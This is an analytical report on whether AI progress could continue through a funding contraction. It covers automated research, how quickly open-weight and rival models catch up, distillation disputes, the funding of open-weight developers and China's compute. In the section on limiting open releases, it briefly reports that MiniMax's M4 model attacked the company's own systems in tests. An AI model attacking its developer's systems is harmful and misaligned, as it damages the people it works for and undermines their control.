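Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in training compute or human staff, which is close to the situation of a developer that has lost its funders. In their model, it could if the following product is greater than 1:

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimate is 1, because both were roughly tripling every year. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's capabilities index for a given improvement in efficiency. With these values, progress would sustain itself if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive.

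They estimate that the real figure has been no more than about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Self-reported gains like this are probably too high, and if the true gain was twofold, the figure is only about 4%.

But the threshold is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then exceed the threshold, but the twofold gain would not. So the present data can't rule out self-sustaining progress, but they don't show that it has begun. The calculation also leaves out the finding that some gains need larger scale, which would make it harder to progress on a fixed number of chips.

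AI may run out of the easiest improvements, too. It is best at problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a piece of software run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's speed can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to come in spurts, which end when the parts that AI can't improve begin to limit the rest.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Better algorithms should offset some of this demand. If they cut the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could run nine times as many automated researchers on the same chips after two years. The developer would then have many more ideas to test, but no more chips for large training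 runs.

Anthropic has not used its AI researchers to save money, and its compute spending is still growing fourfold a year. But a company whose chips have become more productive has good reason to buy more of them, so this growth doesn't prove that AI can't replace compute.

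## How soon do others match a frontier model?

Other developers usually match a new frontier model within months. Rivals that keep their models' parameters private have often done it within weeks. Open-weight models take roughly three to eight months, and models small enough to run on a home computer take six to twelve. A capability that has reached the public would therefore probably survive the loss of the company that created it. But these delays are weak evidence that the followers could lead the frontier themselves, because much of their speed comes from having someone to follow.

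### Open-weight models

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the world's best models, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The delay averaged four months, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

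This test sets a low bar for catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores, and an open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the delay rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

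The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, borrows a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit all the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

By this measure, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

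*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. It measures each open-weight model's delay from the date a closed model first reached the same score on another combined index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, because the delay grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

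The table adds estimates for particular skills. The figure for task length comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The cybersecurity figures come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GLM-5.2, and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which tested GLM-5.3. The last row covers a furniture assembly test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

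| Open-weight model or period | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| Best available, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
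| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Best available, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | 7 months |

### Why the real delay may be longer

Developers choose which results to publish and can tune their models to well-known tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. Its estimate of the gap was about six months longer than DeepSeek's, and some of its scores show where the difference came from.

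| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles | No | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 78% |

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking challenges were public and V4 Pro still did badly on them. V4 Pro looked strong mostly on tests where GPT-5.5 was close to full marks and had little room to show a lead. CAISI's ratings across all the tests imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 13 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

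*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in July 2026, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cybersecurity.

Some evidence also suggests that the gap is narrowing. AISI's range for cybersecurity is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. In Mozilla's trend lines, the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months, so open-weight models would catch up within a year. But METR's latest update puts the frontier's doubling time at about 3.6 months, and at that rate open-weight models are no longer gaining.

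The same delay also matters more when the frontier moves faster. When the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the best one can handle tasks about half as long, and a model eight months behind can handle tasks about a fifth as long.

### Models on a home computer

People could keep using a model that runs on their own graphics card even if every commercial data centre closed. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The gap was 6.3 months on a combined index and about 7.4 months on difficult science questions, but 12.4 months when people voted for the answer they preferred.

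The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. About 9 of its 32 gigabytes go to the text being processed and other overheads. Compressed parameters take about half a byte each, so the rest can hold roughly 40 billion. Models that reason at length need more memory for their text, which would reduce the limit to about 25 billion parameters. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 20 such cards just to hold it.

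Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the delay may be longer in real use. The estimate also predates most of the progress on long tasks described earlier, and those tasks depend heavily on processing a lot of text.

### Rival closed developers

Other closed developers catch up much faster. The table uses the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published with its estimate of the open-weight delay.

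| Model | Score | Rival that passed it | Score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 153.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), December 2025 | 153.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 155.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI), February 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | 14 |
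| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.7 | 14 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so some of these models may have been equally capable. Nobody can copy a model and train a new one in two weeks, so the three companies were working in parallel, with large amounts of compute and many of the same ideas. If one of them lost its funders, the other two would already be at or near the frontier, unless the same shock hit them too.

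A large budget doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points. This was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February, but two other models were still ahead (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 was reported to have scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its 8-point lead over Argon was as large as the average open-weight gap that spring.

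### How capabilities spread

Reading published papers is the cheapest way to catch up, and DeepSeek relied heavily on them for DeepSeek-V3. But the leaders read papers too, including those that describe open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even with a complete recipe, a follower needs perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader makes further progress.

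Sometimes knowing that a result is possible is enough for others to match it, because they can put all their effort into one approach without worrying that it might be a dead end. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, even though they had limited information about it.

Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. When funding is plentiful, this probably helps the leaders more, because they pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If funding shrank, knowledge could flow away from the leaders instead. Researchers who lost their jobs at a frontier developer would spread its methods quickly, as Stability AI's researchers did when they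 founded Black Forest Labs.

At the rates given earlier, better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by a factor of about 4.5 a year. If a model cost $100 million to train, a follower could match it for about $22 million after one year and $5 million after two. Rising compute rental prices slowed this fall in cost in 2026, but a glut of second-hand chips would speed it up.

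In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this can cut the compute needed to reach broadly similar abilities several-fold. That would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage but not eliminate it.

### How DeepSeek-R1 matched o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning before an answer. OpenAI did not explain the method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

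DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and it released R1 as an open-weight model on January 20, 2025. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind, the exact time between its release and o1-preview's. The full version of o1 had been available for less than seven weeks when R1 came out.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3. In its first experiment, called R1-Zero, the model tried each problem many times. A program checked the final answers and gave a reward for correct ones, so nobody had to write examples of good reasoning. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

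advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct answers. Over thousands of steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

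R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand written examples and added further rounds of training afterwards. It then used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. The developers' own scores are below.

| Model | AIME | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
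| o1 | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics but not in science, where knowledge matters more. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did almost as well as R1 on the easier mathematics test but much worse on the other two tests.

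DeepSeek took four months to react to o1-preview, but OpenAI's lead was longer than that. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a promising internal project on mathematical reasoning, then called Q*. That project later led to o1. Counting from the Reuters report, DeepSeek was about 14 months behind. OpenAI had spent much of that time finding out whether the approach would work, which DeepSeek learned as soon as o1-preview came out.

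### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which its terms of service forbid. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill them. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

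DeepSeek had already answered the charge about R1 in 2025, during Nature's review of its paper. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web pages that may include AI-written text. Others accused the American companies of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, said Anthropic had itself stolen training data on a massive scale. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These accusations don't affect how much distillation helps.

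The exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported would have mattered much more to MiniMax than to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If its exchanges were the same length, DeepSeek would have collected just over 1 billion. By comparison, distilling R1 into another model has taken about 4 billion. Unless DeepSeek collected far more without being caught, copying Claude can't explain much of its progress.

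Distillation also can't entirely replace a follower's own research. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, notes that strong reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that has copied another model's answers still needs chips and suitable practice tasks for that training.

### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Falling costs may not let every developer catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better hardware and algorithms. More developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model with the money it already spends (the performance effect). The developers that spend most therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

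Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model and a follower can spend $100 million. If costs fall 4.5-fold in a year, an equally capable model would then cost about $220 million. More companies could afford that, but the follower still couldn't. If the leader spends another $1 billion on its next model, it gets 4.5 times as much effective compute, enough to roughly double the time horizon by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate.

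The follower's delay depends on the gap in spending and on how fast its own effective compute grows:

delay in years = ln(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ ln(yearly growth of follower's effective compute)

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and its budget stays fixed, it needs about 18 months to match the leader's old model. If it triples its budget every year, its effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and the delay falls to 11 months. If distillation also cuts the compute it needs by two-thirds, the delay falls to between five and six months, which is close to the measured delays. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

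If a funding contraction froze the follower's budget, the follower would therefore take longer to catch up, even if the leader had stopped advancing. With distillation but no budget growth, the follower would need about ten months.

*Meek Models*, summarised by MIT IDE (2026), argues that followers will eventually come close to the leaders anyway. Both views can be right about different tasks. A translation of a simple letter can hardly get better, so followers eventually catch up on that task. Nobody has found a similar limit for tasks that take months.

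### Following is easier than leading

If the leaders stopped training new models, the followers would close most of the gap within a year. After that, the frontier would advance only as fast as the followers could push it. They would no longer have leaders to distil from or to show them which approaches work.

In the research equation used earlier, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to experimental compute raised to the power λ. A follower with the leader's current methods but a tenth of its compute would improve those methods 10^(−λ) times as fast. If λ is 0.5, that is 32% of the leader's speed, so the follower's efficiency would grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for the leader. If λ is 1, the follower's efficiency would grow about 1.13-fold a year.

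This is too pessimistic if the followers work together. Ten of them sharing every result would together have as much compute as the leader, though they would waste some of it repeating one another's experiments. Chinese developers have also made advances of their own. DeepSeek, for example, published the method of comparing answers within a group months before o1 appeared. A follower that catches up also has a better chance of making the next breakthrough, because it starts from the leader's level.

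The record gives little reason to expect followers to take the lead. FutureSearch finds that no open-weight model has ever held first place outright on the broad indexes. Even when DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's combined score in December 2024, GPT-4o was seven months old and OpenAI had already released o1.

### If the strongest models stay private

These delays all count from the day a company releases or announces a model. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the internal models were, say, six months ahead, a follower three to eight months behind the public frontier would be 9 to 14 months behind the internal one. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, followers might appear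 to catch up completely while falling further behind the internal models.

Secrecy would close some channels more than others. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, and companies would publish less about their models. Staff would still change jobs, and compute would still get cheaper. Rivals would also still learn what is possible if the companies announced their results.

One recent case suggests that restricting access does not delay followers for long if everyone knows the model exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations because of its cybersecurity skills. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.ai's open-weight model had similar skills. Z.ai could have learned from other public models in the meantime, so the case is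 weaker evidence of how soon others would match a developer that kept everything private.

A private model would also be easier to lose. If its owner went bankrupt, nobody else would have a copy, and the public would have no later version to fall back on. A buyer would probably preserve the weights because they would be valuable, but it might also keep them private. While the original owner still had the model, it could use it to speed up its own research, which would widen its lead.

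Keeping the best model private also costs money. The developer would have to rely on weaker models for income, and these compete with open-weight models only a few months behind. It would probably have to charge less for them, and would then depend more on investors to fund the next frontier model.

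## Could the makers of open-weight models carry on alone?

Most makers of open-weight models would probably survive a deep cut in the American hyperscalers' budgets, because most of the strongest are Chinese companies with Chinese investors. Advancing the frontier would be much harder for them, because Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and AI developers there still prefer to train on American chips.

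### Who pays for open-weight models

The table lists the main developers of late 2026. The scores are for DeepSWE, a public coding test. They come from the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with its own model, Ergo, except for DeepSeek's, which comes from 吕 (2026), *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*. The last column is a judgement about how a deep cut in the hyperscalers' spending would affect each developer's open-weight work.

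| Developer | Open-weight model | DeepSWE score | Main source of money | Effect of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78% | Private Chinese investors | Weakened |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 74% | Retail and cloud business | Could end |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) | GLM 5.3 | 70% | Hong Kong shareholders | Weakened |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro | 63% | Founder and Chinese companies | Mostly spared |
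| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | 59% | Private investors | Weakened |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | 57% | Advertising | Could end |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4% | Chip sales | Weakened |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-Max | – | Online retail and cloud business | Mostly spared |
| MiniMax (China) | H3 | – | Hong Kong shareholders | Weakened |

On this test the best open-weight models are level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 75%, but they are far behind it on longer work. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 73%, Ergo 21% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 13%. Amazon chose those tasks, so Ergo's lead over Kimi may not mean much, but Amazon had no reason to exaggerate Anthropic's lead over Ergo.

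DeepSeek's first backer was High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, raising more than $7 billion. Liang put in a large share himself and kept control, according to Dina (2026), *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. A second round followed in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites earlier reports that this round would raise 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) at a valuation of $91.7 billion. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the amount, but company records show that the new investors hold 17.3%, which would be worth about 106 billion yuan at that valuation.

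The internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL contributed the most to the second round, with about 9.6% each. DeepSeek could therefore lose any one of these investors without much harm. But $15.7 billion is not much by frontier standards, since it would have paid Anthropic's compute bill for less than five months at the third-quarter rate.

Moonshot is in a weaker position because it depends more on investors' optimism. Its run-rate revenue was $300 million in June, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and by October investors valued it at about $50 billion, nearly 170 times that revenue. Anthropic's valuation in November was about 22 times its yearly revenue. Moonshot's revenue has probably grown since it released Kimi K3 in July, but the company still plans to raise up to $5 billion in a Hong Kong share sale in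 early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026). A collapse in American AI stocks would make that sale harder. Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so they can raise money by selling more shares, but only at the market price.

The Chinese developers also share backers. Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned phone company China Mobile have all invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot and funds its own Qwen models. These companies don't depend on American hyperscalers, but if two or three of them stopped investing, several open-weight developers would lose funding at the same time.

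Amazon and Meta pay for their open-weight models out of the same budgets that a contraction would cut. Nvidia pays for its models from chip sales, mostly to companies building data centres. Mistral is exposed too, because one of its largest investors is ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories and would lose orders in a slump. ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral in 2025.

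If Amazon and Meta both withdrew, users would lose the best American open-weight models but could still download Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, so the range of models would shrink more than their quality would fall.

### Why companies give their models away

Some companies give models away because they earn money from the computing needed to run them. Amazon and Alibaba rent out chips, and Nvidia sells them. Amazon offers its open-weight model Ergo through its Bedrock service. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo runs more than five times as fast in a mode that uses Amazon's own newest chips. Anyone can run Ergo elsewhere, but Amazon hopes that many customers will run it on Amazon's service.

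This motive would persist in a downturn and might even get stronger, because a cloud company with idle chips has good reason to offer customers a free model to run on them. But an old model would serve that purpose too, even one that someone else paid to train. The motive would therefore keep open-weight models online without giving anyone much reason to train better ones.

Moonshot uses open weights to reach customers it doesn't have enough chips to serve. Cloud companies download Kimi K3, run it on their own chips and sell access to it. The licence lets almost anyone use the model freely, but a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its total revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months (华尔街见闻, *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*). Some smaller cloud companies have signed, and in August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to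 30% of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

Royalties could continue after investors left, because they come from people using the model, but they would have to grow enormously to pay for frontier research. To collect $5 billion a year at 30%, Moonshot would need other companies to sell nearly $17 billion of Kimi services, about a quarter of Anthropic's yearly revenue. The talks also tie Moonshot to the American hyperscalers, whose customers would buy less in a slump.

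Open releases can also impress investors. In July, Moonshot was completing a funding round that valued it at $31.5 billion, and *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) attributes its rush to raise more to the success of Kimi K3. But this only works while investors are willing to put money in. Free models can also hurt competitors. 吕 points out that strong open-weight models reduce the profits that closed developers can expect, which leaves them less to spend on their next model. This also depends on investors, because there would be little to gain from hurting developers that were already failing.

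Conviction may last longer. Liang, who controls DeepSeek, repeatedly told investors in May that he was still committed to building artificial general intelligence (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). China's president, Xi Jinping, also said in July that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into that line, because the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable, and he thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance the two.

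Chinese developers were already charging more in 2026, before any downturn. Goldman Sachs predicted in July that more of them would make cloud companies pay to host their models, and Alibaba was reportedly planning terms for Qwen3.8-Max similar to Moonshot's. In August, DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Pro's output on its own service from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27 yuan at busy times. If money became scarce, developers would probably keep publishing weights but attach stricter licences, or publish them only after selling private access for a while.

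### When companies stop releasing weights

Meta shows how quickly a rich company can change its policy on open weights. It released the Llama 2 weights in July 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the way forward. He became more cautious after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, and in 2026 Meta kept its new Muse models closed. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a small model, and released Muse Spark Open in October. But Meta is keeping its stronger Muse Wonder model proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

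Meta was roughly doubling its capital spending at the time, so money was not the problem. Those relying on its next open-weight model are therefore exposed to changes in its strategy as well as its finances.

A shortage of money did stop 01.AI, a Beijing startup founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, from training very large models. Its open-weight Yi models were among the best available in late 2023. By early 2025 it had given up training at that scale, which Lee said only big technology companies could afford, and had started selling services built on DeepSeek's models. Its customers could carry on because another developer was still publishing better models, but there might be no such developer if funding fell across the industry.

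Alibaba, by contrast, had always kept its best Qwen models, the Max series, to itself, but in August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a few weeks earlier, so competition may have pushed Alibaba to publish them. If so, losing a few open-weight developers could make the others more likely to close their models.

Safety is another reason to limit open releases. In December 2026, MiniMax said it had left some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model after M4 broke published cryptographic schemes and attacked MiniMax's own systems in tests. DeepSeek adopted stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, describes these decisions as part of a wider trend. As open-weight models get closer to the frontier, their makers will have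 more such abilities to worry about.

### How much compute China has

Chinese companies spend a small fraction of what American ones do. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Together that is about $41 billion a year, less than 6% of the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta may spend in 2026. The comparison understates Chinese spending because it leaves out Tencent, Huawei and the phone companies, and both plans may have grown since. But even if the Chinese total were three times as large, the four American companies would be spending about six times that.

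China's largest sites are much smaller too. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's biggest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took three months at Colossus 2 would take more than three and a half years at Horinger.

China has plenty of electricity, but it can't make enough advanced chips. Huawei, its best-known maker of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia in two steps that multiply together:

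Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of memory supply × ratio of compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much compute. By 2028, Chinese factories should have narrowed the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's chips will have improved faster and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so Nvidia would still produce about 99 times as much. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

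On those figures, an American bust alone would not make Huawei the leading supplier. Even if Nvidia's output in 2028 were 90% lower than Epoch AI expects, it would be about ten times Huawei's.

Chinese chips are good enough for some of the work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models for customers and have begun to power training. Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says this still needs checking. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If developers couldn't get Western chips, they could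 train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

### Would an American bust help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would gain in the long run. In its account, American companies that ran short of money would raise prices and focus on rich customers and military contracts. Chinese developers, funded by the state as well as private investors, could then sell cheap models to everyone else, especially in developing countries. Customers who had built their systems around Chinese models would find it expensive to switch back.

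Part of this argument is now out of date. Chatham House thought that language models were reaching a plateau, but the length of tasks they can complete has since grown more than tenfold. It also said that closed models were not yet financially sustainable, but Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. A bust is still possible, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on what would cause one.

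The prediction about customers is plausible. Developers around the world already use Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months of 2026, about seven times as many as Google's open models, according to figures in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's automated systems can download the same model thousands of times, but they suggest that many customers would know of an alternative if American prices rose.

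However, higher American prices are far from certain. A glut of data-centre capacity could push them down, as happened after the telecoms bust, and that would shrink China's price advantage.

Winning customers would not by itself put Chinese developers at the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's lasting advantage was its total compute, and a bust would leave most of those chips running. At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers had about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies together. If the hyperscalers had stopped buying then and China's stock had doubled every year, China would have needed nearly four years to catch up:

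years to catch up = ln(14) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 3.8

Chinese developers could catch up sooner by buying or renting American chips. At the end of 2025 they owned the equivalent of about one million H100s. In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which China buys three million H200s in 2026. That purchase would have quadrupled China's stock, and Chinese factories could not have produced as much computing power before 2028 or 2029. In a bust, Nvidia would lobby hard for permission to sell to China, one of its few remaining growing markets.

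Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the rules don't limit how much advanced computing Chinese companies may rent from American cloud companies, and that nobody outside those cloud companies knows how much they use. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, DeepSeek's $15.7 billion would rent about 650,000 H100s for a year. If a glut pushed the rent down to $0.93, the price in the earlier bankruptcy example, the same money would rent 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

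This is the best argument for expecting a bust to help China, but it depends on what the American government does. Chatham House thinks that Washington might respond with tighter export controls, though smuggling would make them hard to enforce. If Washington also restricted renting, the glut would be of little use to Chinese developers.

Chinese developers would also have to do more of their own research if there were no new American models to follow or distil. Slower releases of Nvidia chips would hold them back too. Huawei would be less affected, because it relies on Chinese factories and customers, but it starts from a very low base.

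A bust would therefore probably narrow the gap between the two countries, mostly because American developers would slow down. Chinese developers might eventually take the lead, but with much less compute than the Americans use now, so the frontier would almost certainly advance more slowly.

### What users could do with existing weights

Even if every open-weight developer stopped, people could keep running the models already published. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the model runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Its 816 billion parameters would take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each, but it uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Each computer can read 1.2 terabytes from memory per second, so if the two took turns they could produce at most about 29 tokens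 a second. That is fast enough for one person, though slow for long tasks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least three such computers, even at half a byte per parameter.

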